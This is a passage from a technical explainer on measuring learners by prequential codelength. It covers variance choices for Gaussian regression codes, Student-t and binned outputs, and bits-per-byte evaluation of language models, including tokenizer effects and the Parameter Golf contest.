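| Past prediction errors | (a s₀² + Σ eᵢ²) / (a + t − 1), summed over i < t |
| Held-back past data | MSE on values that Bob has but the network didn't train on |
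| The network itself | s²(xₜ), a second output that depends on the input |
| A Bayesian average | No single value: an average over all plausible variances |

If two learners are scored with the same constant variance, the one with the lower total squared error has the shorter codelength, whatever the variance is. But no constant variance suits a learner throughout, because one that matches its errors on the first block is too large once the learner has improved.

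A running estimate of the variance adapts to the learner's errors. The *a* imaginary errors of size s₀ have the same purpose as the imaginary digits in the counting code. Without them, a perfect first prediction would set the next variance to zero. The errors in the sum are fair evidence because the learner made each prediction before seeing the value. But old errors stay in the average long after the learner has improved, so it often helps to discount them or use only the latest block.

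Alice can hold back some data to measure the errors of the current network instead of those of its predecessors. This leaves fewer values for training, and a small held-back set gives a noisy estimate. If she holds back 25 values and the errors are Gaussian, the noise adds about 0.03 bits per value on average, or 8 bits over a block of 250.

The Bayesian average treats the variance as unknown. If the prior is worth a imaginary errors of size s₀, averaging the Gaussian over all variances gives a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails:

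p(e) = Γ((ν+1)/2) / (Γ(ν/2) τ √(πν)) × (1 + e²/(ντ²))^(−(ν+1)/2).

Here Γ is the gamma function, τ² is the running estimate from the table, and ν = a + t − 1 is the number of errors used in that estimate, of which a are imaginary and t − 1 are real. The Student-t curve approaches a Gaussian as ν grows, so the difference matters mainly early on. With a variance estimated from five Gaussian errors, a Gaussian code wastes 0.33 bits on the next value on average, while the Student-t code wastes 0.15. With only one or two errors, the expected length of the Gaussian code is infinite. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) lists a robust sequential method for linear regression that uses the Student-t distribution.

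### Why training residuals understate the variance

It is most convenient to estimate a variance from the network's residuals, which are its errors on its training data. Bob can compute them too, but they are too small because training fits part of the noise.

In linear regression, we can calculate how much the training residuals underestimate the error on new data. If a model with k coefficients trains on n values with noise variance σ², its average squared residual is σ²(1 − k/n). Its average squared error on new outputs at the same inputs is σ²(1 + k/n), because it has fitted some of the training noise, which distorts its predictions. With 50 coefficients and 100 values, the true error is three times the residual estimate, and by the wrong-variance formula the code wastes 0.65 bits per value. With 90 coefficients, the ratio is 19 and the waste is 10.9 bits per value.

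In the extreme case, a large neural network can fit every training value exactly. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes how the variances collapse toward zero when such a network also learns them. For one value with variance v and error e, the derivative of the log loss with respect to v is (v − e²)/(2v²). Once e is close to zero, this is about 1/(2v), which is positive, so gradient descent keeps reducing v. The derivative grows as v shrinks, so the collapse accelerates.

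A variance near zero can greatly increase a codelength. If the standard deviation s falls to 0.01 and the next error is 1.0, that one value takes more than 7,000 bits. Alice can limit this increase by setting a minimum variance, but she should still estimate the variance from values the network hasn't trained on.

### An example with four blocks

Suppose two learners, A and B, each predict 1,000 values in four blocks of 250. Before each block, they train on all the earlier blocks. The table gives their MSE on each block and how many bits longer A's code is than B's. In the "tuned" column, the variance used to code each block is the learner's MSE on that block. In the last column, it is the learner's MSE on the previous block, or 1 for the first block.

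| Block | MSE of A | MSE of B | A − B, tuned | A − B, previous block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 165 | 108 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 52 | 134 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 28 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.05 | −40 | −23 |
| Total | | | 177 | 247 |

A ends with the lower error, but B has the shorter code in both columns because it learned faster. In the third block, the learners make equally large errors, but A's code is 28 bits longer in the last column. A encodes that block with a variance of 0.2, left over from the second block, while B uses 0.15, which is closer to the actual 0.08. The faster a learner improves, the more bits an out-of-date variance adds to its code.

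Other rules give other leads. The next table shows total codelengths in bits for a rounding step of 0.01, with each number rounded separately.

| Variance | A | B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 8,208 | 8,092 | 115 |
| Average MSE of all earlier blocks, starting at 1 | 7,981 | 7,525 | 456 |
| MSE of the previous block, starting at 1 | 7,603 | 7,355 | 247 |
| Tuned to each block in hindsight | 7,365 | 7,188 | 177 |

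Bob can decode the first three versions but not the last, because its variance for each block depends on values he hasn't received. Alice can fix this by sending each variance at the start of its block. By the ½ log₂ n rule, that takes about 4 bits per block, or 16 bits in total. The resulting code is valid and still more than 200 bits shorter for A than the version based on the previous block. B's lead remains 177 bits, since both learners send four variances.

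The variance rule also changes how many more values A would need before its total codelength fell below B's. If their errors stayed at 0.04 and 0.05, A would use 0.16 fewer bits than B on each further value. A's total would then fall below B's after about 1,100 more values with tuned variances, and after about 1,540 with the previous block's variances. An evaluator should therefore report the variance rule along with the codelength, and use the same rule for every learner.

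### What a wrong variance does to the learning cost

A badly chosen constant also inflates the bits that a prequential code spends on learning. Suppose Alice sends n values scattered around an unknown constant, and predicts each one with the average of the values before it. She uses a fixed variance s², but the true variance is V. After i values, the squared error of the average is V/i in expectation, which adds V/(2s²i) nats to the next value. Over the whole sequence, this comes to about

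(V/s²) × ½ ln n nats.

Grünwald and de Rooij (2018), in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, prove the same growth rate for a broad class of one-parameter models. If V is four times s² and n is 1,000, learning the constant takes about 20 bits. The two-part, NML and Bayesian codes need only ½ log₂ n, or about 5 bits, whatever the true variance.

The Bayesian code avoids the penalty by widening its predictions. With a flat prior on the unknown constant, its predictive variance after i values is s²(1 + 1/i). The expected squared error is V(1 + 1/i), so the ratio of error to variance stays at V/s². The widening adds only ½ ln(1 + 1/i) nats per value to the code, which sums to about ½ ln n over n values.

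A code that predicts with the single best-fitting parameters can be modified in the same way. *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates* (2010) shows that slightly modified codes recover the ½ ln n rate even under misspecification. It also reports that unmodified codes have done substantially worse at model selection in practice. Neural-network evaluations nearly always use unmodified codes. In these evaluations, estimating the variance from held-out errors has part of the same effect as the modification, because those errors already reflect the network's uncertainty about its parameters.

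### Variances that depend on the input

A network with a second output, s²(x), can use a narrow Gaussian for inputs that are easy to predict from and a wide one for inputs that are hard. Statisticians call this heteroscedastic regression. The usual training method jointly optimises both outputs to minimise the Gaussian log loss.

Training a network on the Gaussian log loss can make its predictions less accurate. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) tried to fit a sine wave of height 0.4 with noise of only 0.01. A network trained on squared error fitted it within 100,000 updates, but one trained on the Gaussian log loss still fitted it badly after 10 million.

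The cause is the gradient for the mean, which is the error divided by the variance. Early in training, the network fits some stretches of the wave better than others. It raises the variance on the poorly fitted stretches to match its errors, which shrinks their gradients. On the well-fitted stretches, the variance falls and the gradients grow. Training therefore favors the stretches the network already predicts well. In the sine experiment, the worst stretch eventually got about a hundredth of the weight it would have had under equal weighting.

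Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each value's log loss by s^(2β) and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary log loss, while β = 1 trains the mean exactly as squared error would. They recommend starting with β = 0.5. On a task of predicting how a robot arm moves an object, this cut the typical error by 41% compared with the ordinary loss. The weighted loss isn't a codelength, so an evaluator still has to compute the trained network's ordinary log loss.

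Later work disagrees about how common the problem is. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) still describes joint training as unstable. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) repeats the warning that a network may predict a high variance where its mean is poor, instead of improving the mean. It tests another remedy, in which the network outputs two values, the mean divided by the variance and the negative inverse of the variance. This stabilised training but could reduce accuracy on noiseless data, where the ordinary Gaussian loss had done better than squared error.

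Jordahn and colleagues, by contrast, had little trouble fitting the mean on molecules, photographs of faces and tabular data, as long as they trained until the mean stopped improving. They suspect that others stopped too early because they were monitoring the log loss. Early stopping can't explain the result of the sine experiment, which ran a hundred times longer than was necessary with squared error. But that experiment has almost no noise, which makes the imbalance between well-fitted and badly fitted stretches unusually severe.

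Jordahn and colleagues did find that the variances collapsed. Jointly trained networks had extremely poor log losses on new data, although they often ranked easy and hard cases correctly. Multiplying all the variances by one constant, fitted on held-out data, corrected most of the problem.

They also tested a simpler procedure, which trains the network on squared error, freezes it, and then fits the variances on held-back data. Small linear functions of the network's internal layers each predict a variance, and the final distribution is an average of the resulting Gaussians, all centred on the network's prediction. For one energy property of small molecules, the log loss was −3.46 nats, compared with −2.85 for the same network with a constant variance, a saving of 0.88 bits per molecule with the same point predictions. With UMA, a large pretrained chemistry model, the saving was 2.4 bits.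 On one molecular property, 200 held-back molecules were enough to outperform the jointly trained networks.

The procedure suits prequential coding. The held-back values come from earlier blocks, so Bob can repeat the fit, and a bad variance estimate can't damage the predictions. β-NLL had a better log loss on a dataset of Californian house prices, so the procedure isn't always the best choice. But a prequential evaluation trains many networks, some on very little data, and the total codelength includes any run that fails. Reliability therefore matters more here than when a researcher can discard a bad run.

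### Outliers, heavy tails and mixtures

The Gaussian code is sensitive to outliers even when the variance is well estimated. Its codelength grows with the square of the error, so an error of ten standard deviations takes 72 bits more than a perfect prediction. A few faulty measurements can therefore determine which of two learners has the shorter codelength.

With a Student-t distribution, the codelength grows only with the logarithm of a large error. At ν = 5, an error of 10τ takes about 13 bits more than a perfect prediction. If the errors are Gaussian with variance τ², the Student-t uses about 0.05 bits more per value than a Gaussian with that variance would. Over 1,000 values that adds 48 bits, less than the 59 bits the Student-t saves on a single error of 10τ.

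Seitzer and colleagues found the same trade-off. On 12 standard regression datasets, a network with a Student-t output was statistically tied for the best log-likelihood on 10, compared with 3 for the ordinary Gaussian. On the robot-arm task, it beat the best β-NLL network by 5.8 nats per prediction, even though its typical error was 22% larger. They suspect it does better because it allows for uncertainty about the variance. The two robot-arm networks therefore rank differently by squared error than by codelength, because their output distributions have different shapes.

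Unlike a single Gaussian, a mixture of Gaussians can have several peaks, which helps when an input is compatible with two quite different outcomes. A mixture can also limit the codelength of large errors, as mixing in a uniform distribution does for labels. If Alice gives 1% of the weight to a Gaussian ten times as wide as the usual one, an error of ten standard deviations takes about 11 bits more than a perfect prediction, instead of 72.

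A Gaussian mixture also has to learn its variances, so it can fail in the same way as a single Gaussian. In *Decoding-based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025), the test log loss of a network with a Gaussian-mixture output ranged from 0.05 to 7.49 across 11 datasets. Its loss was the lowest of four methods on four of these datasets and by far the highest on several others.

### Binned outputs and numbers written as digits

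Another option is to divide the range of possible values into bins and treat regression as classification. The network gives a probability to every bin, so no variance is needed. If the bin width w is larger than the rounding step d, Alice also has to send the value's position within the bin, which takes log₂(w/d) bits. Leaving this term out would make coarse bins look better than fine ones.

In *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks*, Bornschein, Chiappa and colleagues (2021) computed prequential codelengths for networks trained on small amounts of data, using temperature calibration to limit overconfidence. They knew of no similar method for continuous outputs, so they sorted continuous values into bins. Jordahn and colleagues calibrate Gaussian outputs by rescaling the variances with a single factor, so calibration no longer requires binning.

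Bins can represent a distribution of any shape, but the network has to learn their probabilities from data. Song and Bahri give a formula for the trade-off when the aim is to estimate a smooth density f on the interval from 0 to 1. With 2^k bins and N samples, the expected squared error of the estimated density, added up over the interval, is about

(4^(−k)/12) ∫ f′(y)² dy + 2^k/N.

The first term measures the detail that wide bins miss, and it falls by a factor of four each time the number of bins doubles. The second measures the noise from having few samples in each bin, and it doubles when the number of bins does. The best number of bins therefore grows roughly with the cube root of the number of samples, N, so eight times as much data supports twice as many bins. In their experiment with 16,384 samples from a bell curve, about 32 bins were best, which matches the formula. In a prequential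 code, N starts near zero, so a number of bins that suits the end of the sequence is too large for the beginning.

Song and Bahri's main proposal avoids much of this problem by writing the number as a string of digits. A small Transformer predicts each digit from the input and the digits before it. Three decimal digits distinguish 1,000 bins, but the network chooses among only ten options at each step. The first digit splits the range into wide bins that a few samples can fill, and later digits refine them. With 1,024 samples and more than nine binary digits, the digit model estimated the density much better than the formula predicts, while an ordinary histogram output followed the formula closely. Song and Bahri suggest that the digit model is biased towards smooth distributions.

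The digit models had a lower log loss than the histogram on all 11 datasets. Their losses ranged from 0.01 to 0.58, and the histogram's from 0.18 to 2.32. The comparison between the digit models and the mixture needs more caution, because it compares a density with probabilities.

Digit models can also place a small probability on extremely large numbers, especially if they write an exponent. This barely affects the codelength, but even 1% of the probability can move the distribution's mean a long way. Song and Bahri found that rare outliers badly harmed predictions based on the mean. A model can therefore have a short codelength but a very large squared error if the mean is used as its prediction instead of the median.

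*Bayesian Flow Networks* (Graves, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for generating images and text, also distinguishes continuous data from binned data. Instead of sending one message per value, Alice sends Bob a series of increasingly accurate noisy copies, and Bob improves his prediction after each one. With bits-back coding, each copy takes as many bits as the divergence between Alice's noise distribution and Bob's prediction of the copy. Alice then sends the exact value in a final message.

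### Choosing the size of a regression network

The simplest prequential score for regression is the sum of squared prediction errors, with no variance term. Rissanen proposed it under the name predictive least squares. It ranks models exactly as a Gaussian code with one constant variance would. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) reports that for large samples it behaves much like the Bayesian information criterion, which adds ½ ln n nats per parameter, and that both eventually select the model that generated the data if it is among the candidates. The sum contains no explicit penalty for parameters, but larger models are penalized by the extra errors they make while they still have little data.

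In *Prequential and Cross-Validated Regression Estimation*, Modha and Masry (1998) used the prequential score to choose the number of hidden units in a neural network, twenty years before Blier and Ollivier measured deep networks with prequential codes. They drew 300 points from a fifth-degree polynomial, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, and divided the points into 12 blocks of 25. For each network size from 1 to 20 hidden units, they added up the squared errors on each new block.

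The training error kept falling as the network grew, so it couldn't be used to choose a size. The prequential score had a clear minimum at six hidden units. Cross-validation, which leaves out each block in turn and trains on all the others, had a shallow minimum at eight. Its score for a network with 20 units was almost as good, although that network fitted the true curve considerably worse. On a second curve with two sudden jumps, the best size was 12 units by the prequential score and 18, the largest allowed, by cross-validation. Cross-validation also took about 12 times as much computation.

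Modha and Masry concluded that prequential selection is more reliable in practice than cross-validation. Their evidence is thin, since they used one dataset per curve and the networks chosen by both methods fitted the true curves well. Their theorems don't favour the prequential method either, because the upper bound they prove on its error shrinks slightly more slowly with n than the one for cross-validation.

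They also tried a Gaussian version that averages networks of different sizes, weighted by how well each predicted the data. The variance starts at 1 and is afterwards estimated from the training residuals. In both experiments, this version put all the weight on the size already selected by squared error. But the method is risky for larger networks. A network with 20 hidden units has 61 parameters here, and its first training set has 25 points. If training fits those points almost exactly, the estimated variance falls close to zero and the codelength of the next block becomes enormous. The network would then be rejected because of its variance, even if its predictions were reasonable.

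### Squared error as a score for in-context learners

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2025) uses the same kind of score to study in-context learning, in which a network picks up a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. The network reads a series of input–output pairs and predicts the next output. When its outputs are probabilities, the total log loss it minimises in training is exactly a prequential codelength. The network itself is the learner in this code, and it "trains" on the earlier pairs by reading them.

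Two of the tasks Elmoznino and colleagues used were regressions. In the linear task, the output was a random linear function of three inputs plus noise with a variance of 0.04. In the sinusoid task, it was a sum of three sine waves with random amplitudes and no noise. The frequencies were the same in every dataset. The researchers trained the networks on 10,000 such datasets of 1,000 points each, then tested them on 100 new ones.

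They plotted the average squared error on an unseen point against the number of points already seen, and took the area under the curve as the prequential codelength. If the variance is the same at every step, this area is proportional to the part of a Gaussian codelength that depends on the errors. It isn't a number of bits, because they specified no variance or rounding step. In the linear task, the noise suggests a natural value for the variance, s². One unit of area corresponds to 18 bits if s² = 0.04, but only 0.72 bits if s² = 1. The sinusoid task has no noise, so it has no natural value for s².

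They compared three learners:

- A Transformer trained to predict the next, unseen point.
- The same Transformer trained to predict a randomly chosen point that it had already read. A narrow bottleneck kept it from simply looking up the answer.
- An ordinary network that started from random weights and trained on each dataset by gradient descent.

The Transformer trained on unseen points had the smallest area under the curve in both tasks. Its advantage over the second Transformer was largest after few points and vanished after many. The advantage was also larger for sinusoids than for linear functions, and it grew when Elmoznino and colleagues gave the sinusoid task more input dimensions. The ordinary network did poorly with little data and caught up as the data increased. Weight decay and early stopping changed its score on the linear task, but it still trailed the Transformer early in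 the curve.

A separate experiment with noisy straight lines and cubic curves shows that the second Transformer was overfitting. The networks had to express their predictions as polynomials of a much higher degree than the true curve. After 15 points, the Transformer trained to predict points it had already read used the high-degree terms to fit the noise, while the one trained to predict unseen points produced curves close to the true ones.

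The two Transformers share an architecture and a set of training tasks, so comparing them gives good evidence that training for prequential prediction discourages overfitting. The comparison with the ordinary network is less even, because the Transformer had already been trained on 10 million points from closely related functions, while the ordinary network started with none. Elmoznino and colleagues note that a complete description must include the learner. The area leaves out the Transformer's learned weights, which take longer to describe than the short program for an ordinary training algorithm.

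The constant variance also makes the area depend mostly on the large early errors and very little on improvements late in the sequence. Suppose one learner's MSE on the noiseless sinusoids falls to 0.001 and another's to 0.0001. Over 500 values, this changes the area by only 0.45. With a variance tuned to each learner's errors, the same difference changes the codelength by 1.66 bits per value, or 830 bits in total. The published curves are therefore evidence of how fast the learners improve from few examples, but a code with an adaptive variance could rank them differently over a long sequence.

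## Measuring language models in bits per byte

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, so it doesn't need a variance or a rounding step. Its codelength for a text is the sum of its log losses. Comparing models is harder, because they often split the same text into different tokens. The program that splits the text, called the tokenizer, has a fixed list of tokens called its vocabulary. A model with longer tokens makes fewer predictions, but each one is harder because it covers more text. Its average loss per token can therefore be higher even when its code for the whole text is shorter.

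Dividing the codelength by the size of the text in bytes puts both models on the same scale. Most software reports the average loss in nats per token, which converts as follows:

bits per byte = nats per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token).

Suppose a short-token model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and its tokens average 4.0 bytes, while a long-token model has a loss of 2.2 nats per token and its tokens average 4.8 bytes. The short-token model has the lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss), 7.4 against 9.0, but it needs 0.721 bits per byte and the long-token model needs only 0.661. For a million bytes of text, the long-token model encodes about 208,000 tokens and the short-token model 250,000, so the long-token model's message is about 60,000 bits shorter despite its higher loss per token.

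The byte count should come from the original text in UTF-8, the standard way of storing characters. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (Maliyawala and Lisal, 2026) lists inconsistent byte counts and bits per token reported as bits per byte among the pitfalls that changed its conclusions.

Bytes are also a poor unit for comparing languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that a Khmer character typically takes three bytes, while a Latin one takes one. A model that uses 3 bits for every character would score 3 bits per byte on Latin text and 1 on Khmer. It is safer to compare the total bits for a text and its translation.

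### What the tokenizer contributes

Papers often call bits per byte "tokenizer-agnostic". Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that it isn't, using networks that have learned nothing. An untrained network gives roughly the same probability to each of the V tokens in its vocabulary, so every token takes log₂ V bits and

bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂ V.

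A larger vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second, and the two changes don't cancel. Schaeffer and Koyejo used byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of symbols. The vocabulary size with the lowest untrained score was about 24,000 tokens for English web text, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. Two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the English text before the network was trained.

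This head start does shorten the code, because the vocabulary is based on counts of strings in actual text, and Alice and Bob both have it already. With single bytes as tokens, an untrained network uses 8 bits per byte. With 24,000 tokens that average 4 bytes, it uses 14.55 / 4, or about 3.6. The saving comes from knowledge of the language that is stored in the vocabulary instead of the network. Bits per byte is therefore a fair score for a tokenizer and a network together, but it doesn't separate their contributions.

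Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no metric can have all three desirable properties: only the true distribution gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and untrained models get equal scores. Bits per byte lacks only the last, which seems the right one to give up if the aim is to measure codelength. Unigram-normalised loss, an alternative that divides each token's probability by the token's frequency, scores the same predictions differently under different tokenizers. Earlier researchers had defended it by citing its correlation of 0.989 with bits per byte, but the correlation fell to 0.057 when Schaeffer and Koyejo removed a confounder.

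The head start doesn't always last through training. Delétang and colleagues trained small networks on Wikipedia with several vocabularies. For a network with 200,000 parameters, moving from single characters to 20,000 tokens cut the compressed text from 22.9% to 19.3% of its original size. For one with 38 million parameters, the same change raised it from 6.4% to 9.0%. The 6.4% is hard to believe, since Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, only reached 8.3% on the same text. The direction of the change is probably more reliable than the exact percentages. Longer tokens fit more text into the context but make each prediction harder, and which effect is larger depends on the network.

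### Several token sequences for one string

*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary of a, ab, b, c, ca and cab, which can spell the string "cab" in four ways: cab, ca+b, c+ab and c+a+b. A model gives some probability to each spelling, and the string's probability is the sum of these probabilities. Evaluators nearly always score only the tokenizer's default spelling, which makes the codelength slightly too long.

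*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that the probabilities of the default spellings can add up to less than 1. Alice can still use the code, because Kraft's inequality only requires a sum of at most 1, but she reserves some codewords for messages she will never send.

Adding up every spelling is impractical. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that the exact sum is #P-hard, which puts it among counting problems with no known fast solution. Chirkova and colleagues instead estimated it by sampling 30 spellings of each test sequence. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, this reduced the codelength of Wikipedia articles from 1.108 to 1.103 bits per character (0.45%). Most of their other reductions were about the same size or smaller. The largest was 2.0%, on transcribed speeches, and reductions tended to be larger for long, rare words and for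 text unlike the training data. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) estimates the sum differently, starting with the spellings that differ from the default in a single token.

The extra spellings can't plausibly overturn the 8% lead in the example above, but they could matter if two models with different tokenizers are within 1% of each other.

### Context, windows and document boundaries

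A test text is usually longer than the model's context, the stretch of text it can process at once, so the evaluator must split the text into windows. If the windows don't overlap, the model predicts the first tokens in each one with almost no preceding text. An evaluator using a sliding window instead moves it forward by a fixed number of tokens, the stride, and scores only the new ones.

The starting code for OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a 2026 contest for very small language models, scored text in separate blocks of 1,024 tokens. The paper *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that entrants who switched to overlapping blocks with a stride of 64 tokens gave each scored token at least 960 tokens of context. This lowered the score by 0.032 bits per byte without changing the model, but it took 16 times as many passes through the network.

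The Wikipedia comparison between Llama 2 and gzip also used different context lengths. Delétang and colleagues fed the language models pieces of 2,048 bytes, while gzip's 32.3% came from the uncut file. When given the same short pieces, gzip compressed the text only to 48.1% of its original size.

More context can also make the score worse if the model never trained on windows that long. Maliyawala and Lisal trained two models of about 350 million parameters on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. One read tokens from a vocabulary of 8,000, and the other read bytes in groups of four. When both scored the same bytes of computer code with the same preceding text, the token model did clearly better, at 0.600 bits per byte against 0.656 for the byte model. But the token model had trained on sequences of 512 tokens, and 2,048 bytes of code is well over 512 tokens. When it scored windows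 of 2,048 bytes, its score rose to 0.843, clearly worse than the byte model's.

Letting each model use its full context is also defensible. On code, the token model's 512 tokens covered only about 900 bytes, and its lead disappeared when each model used its full context. Equal context compares the two as predictors, while full context is closer to what a user would get.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score the start of a document. Many models normally take a special marker there. Without it, the model has nothing from which to predict the first token, so evaluators often leave that token out of the score. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, adds the marker and scores every token, because its models were trained on documents in that form. Adding a marker to a model that normally runs without one can make its predictions worse. *The Right Byte First* (2026) tried this on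 51 sentences with the Qwen tokenizer, which adds none by default. The codelength of the rest of each sentence rose by 74.2% overall, although that text hadn't changed.

If a document is truncated to fit the model's context, the evaluator must count only the bytes of the text that the model scored. Dividing by the bytes of the whole document would make the score too low. *TokEval* scales the byte count by the fraction of the text that the model scored.

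Software settings also affect codelength. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, found that Qwen3-8B needed 2.87 bits per token at a temperature of 1, 3.17 at 0.7 and 3.05 at 1.3, so a temperature that improves a chatbot's answers can increase codelength. They also found that post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, makes it worse at predicting plain text, so raw models should be compared with other raw models. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a report from a company that builds coding models, mentions problems with the probabilities from some inference software, and Magic checked its probabilities in more than one system.

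### Adapting to the test text

A frozen model keeps the same weights from the first test document to the last. Entrants in Parameter Golf also used test-time training, which updates the weights during the test. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes an early accepted version. It scores a chunk of a document, trains a small set of added parameters on that chunk, moves to the next chunk, and discards the additions when the document ends. Later entries also updated the main network, using documents they had already scored. (Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe the updates as coming before the scoring, which the contest's rules forbade.)

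A trained model can be scored on test text while it continues to train on the text it has already predicted. This gives a prequential code that starts from a trained model. The score is legitimate, but it depends on the order and amount of test text, so it isn't comparable with a frozen model's score.

The contest began without a complete set of rules. *Parameter Golf*, a history of the contest on a personal blog, lists four that participants worked out along the way:

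- The probability of a token may depend only on the tokens before it.
- The probabilities of all possible tokens must add up to 1.
- The model must score a chunk before training on it.
- Each token counts once.

Bob can decode the message only if the first three conditions are met. Some methods with impressive scores didn't meet them. One method boosted certain predictions based on whether the next token continued a word, which it determined by looking at that token.

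Another entry mixed the network's predictions with those of an older byte-by-byte compressor. It gave each byte of an n-byte token with probability p a probability of p^(1/n). Suppose three tokens of four bytes each have probability 1/3 and begin with different bytes. Each first byte then gets a "probability" of 0.76, and the three add up to 2.28. By Kraft's inequality, no code has such short codewords. Entries of this kind reported scores between 0.8 and 1.0. The correct calculation adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that begin with a given byte. With that calculation, the older compressor brought no gain.

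A bits-per-byte figure is hard to interpret unless these choices are reported with it. A usable report of the long-token model's score might read: "0.661 bits per byte on 10,000,000 UTF-8 bytes of English news; raw model, frozen weights; default tokenization, start marker added, every token scored; windows of 2,048 tokens, stride 512, no context from earlier documents; temperature 1." Any model compared with it should be scored on the same bytes under the same conditions. To compare the networks alone, both models should also use the same tokenizer.

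### Three totals for one model

People use "compression" for at least three different measurements of a language model, which differ in what Bob has at the start.

| Measurement | What Bob already has | What Alice sends |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | The trained model | New text |
| Prequential codelength | The untrained network and training program | The training text, each batch before the network trains on it |
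| Total size | A program that can run the model | The weights, then the text |

Suppose a network makes one pass through 10 billion bytes of text. Its loss on each batch, measured just before training on that batch, averages 1.1 bits per byte, so the prequential codelength is 11 billion bits. After training, its held-out loss is 0.9 bits per byte, and its loss on the training text is about the same. Its weights fill a 1 GB file. If Alice sends the weights and then the training text, she sends 8 billion bits for the weights and 9 billion for the text, or 1.7 bits per byte of text.

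All of these figures are correct, but they have different uses. The held-out loss measures how well a trained model predicts. The prequential figure suits comparisons between learners because it includes the higher losses from early in training. The total size matters to anyone who has to store or send the model.

### When the weights pay for themselves

Counting the weights as part of the message favours small models on short texts and large models on long ones. The break-even point is

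bytes of text = 8 × extra bytes of model / bits saved per byte.

A 16 MB model occupies 128 million bits. If it saves 0.1 bits per byte compared with whatever Bob could use without it, the savings equal the model's size after 1.28 billion bytes of text. If the model uses 1.06 bits per byte and the alternative is a general-purpose compressor that uses 2.5, this takes only about 89 million bytes.

The fourteenfold expansion with Llama 2 resulted from this trade-off. The table shows other results from Delétang and colleagues for the same billion bytes of Wikipedia, as percentages of the original size. LZMA2 is the compression method that the program 7-Zip uses.

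| Compressor | Size of weights | Text only | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2, uncut file | – | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 6.4 MB | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 2 GB | 11.3% | 211.3% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 140 GB | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

Counting the weights completely reverses the ranking of the three language models. If the percentages held for further text, the largest model would overtake the smallest after about 1.6 trillion bytes. The smallest had trained on the first tenth of the test text. That would be cheating in a held-out test, but it's allowed here because Alice has to send the weights, which contain anything the network memorised.

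Ordinary file compression would hardly shrink the large models, since gzip reduced the weights of one network only to 92.2% of their original size. Rounding the weights more coarsely would lower the break-even point in proportion to the space saved, as long as the predictions stayed about as accurate.

### Parameter Golf: a limit on size

A contest can account for the size of a model's weights by capping it instead of adding it to the score. OpenAI's *Model Craft Parameter Golf Challenge Terms and Conditions* limited the weights and training code to a combined 16 MB, and computing to ten minutes on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors. The score was bits per byte on 50,000 held-out documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. OpenAI received more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants.

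The baseline scored 1.2244, and the best accepted entry reached 1.0565, a reduction of 14%. Paudel and Sheshappanavar give the record as 1.058 because they count only entries submitted by the deadline of 30 April. The sliding window's reduction of 0.032, about a fifth of the total improvement, came from measuring the model better.

Making a file smaller than the 16 MB cap did not improve the score, so entrants filled the space. Storing weights in 6 bits instead of 8 freed roughly 4 MB, which they used for wider and deeper networks. They also enlarged the vocabulary from 1,024 tokens to 8,192, which raised the average token length from 2.4 to 3.7 bytes. If the loss per token had stayed the same, this would have cut the score by 35%. The actual reduction was much smaller because longer tokens are harder to predict and the larger vocabulary took up part of the 16 MB.

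The cap makes the entries comparable, but their scores leave out the size of the weights. For a billion bytes of text, adding the full 16 MB would raise the winning score from 1.06 to 1.18 bits per byte.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared entries with and without each technique to estimate which techniques had helped. Among the strongest entries, the clearest gain, 0.080 bits per byte, was associated with blending in a simple model that counts short sequences of tokens. They excluded 48 entries that scored below 0.9 because they suspected leaked test data. But according to the blog history, entries with invalid probabilities scored from 0.8 to 1.0, so some of those may have stayed in the analysis and inflated the gain.

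### Information Capacity: a charge for compute

Yuan and colleagues charge for computation instead of storage. Their measure, Information Capacity, is

(S − L + b) / log₂ F,

where S is the average size of a token's text in bits, L is the log loss per token in bits, and F is the number of arithmetic operations per token. The constant b is an offset, −24 for their mixed test set, which they chose so that large and small models from one family score about the same. They tested 52 open models on samples cut to 1,024 tokens.

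Three of their models illustrate the measure. Bits per byte is L divided by S/8, and each model's figure covers a slightly different stretch of text because the tokenizers differ.

| Model | S | L | Bits per byte | Information Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.80 | 2.868 | 0.679 | 0.205 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.84 | 2.822 | 0.687 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4-9B | 34.82 | 3.027 | 0.695 | 0.229 |

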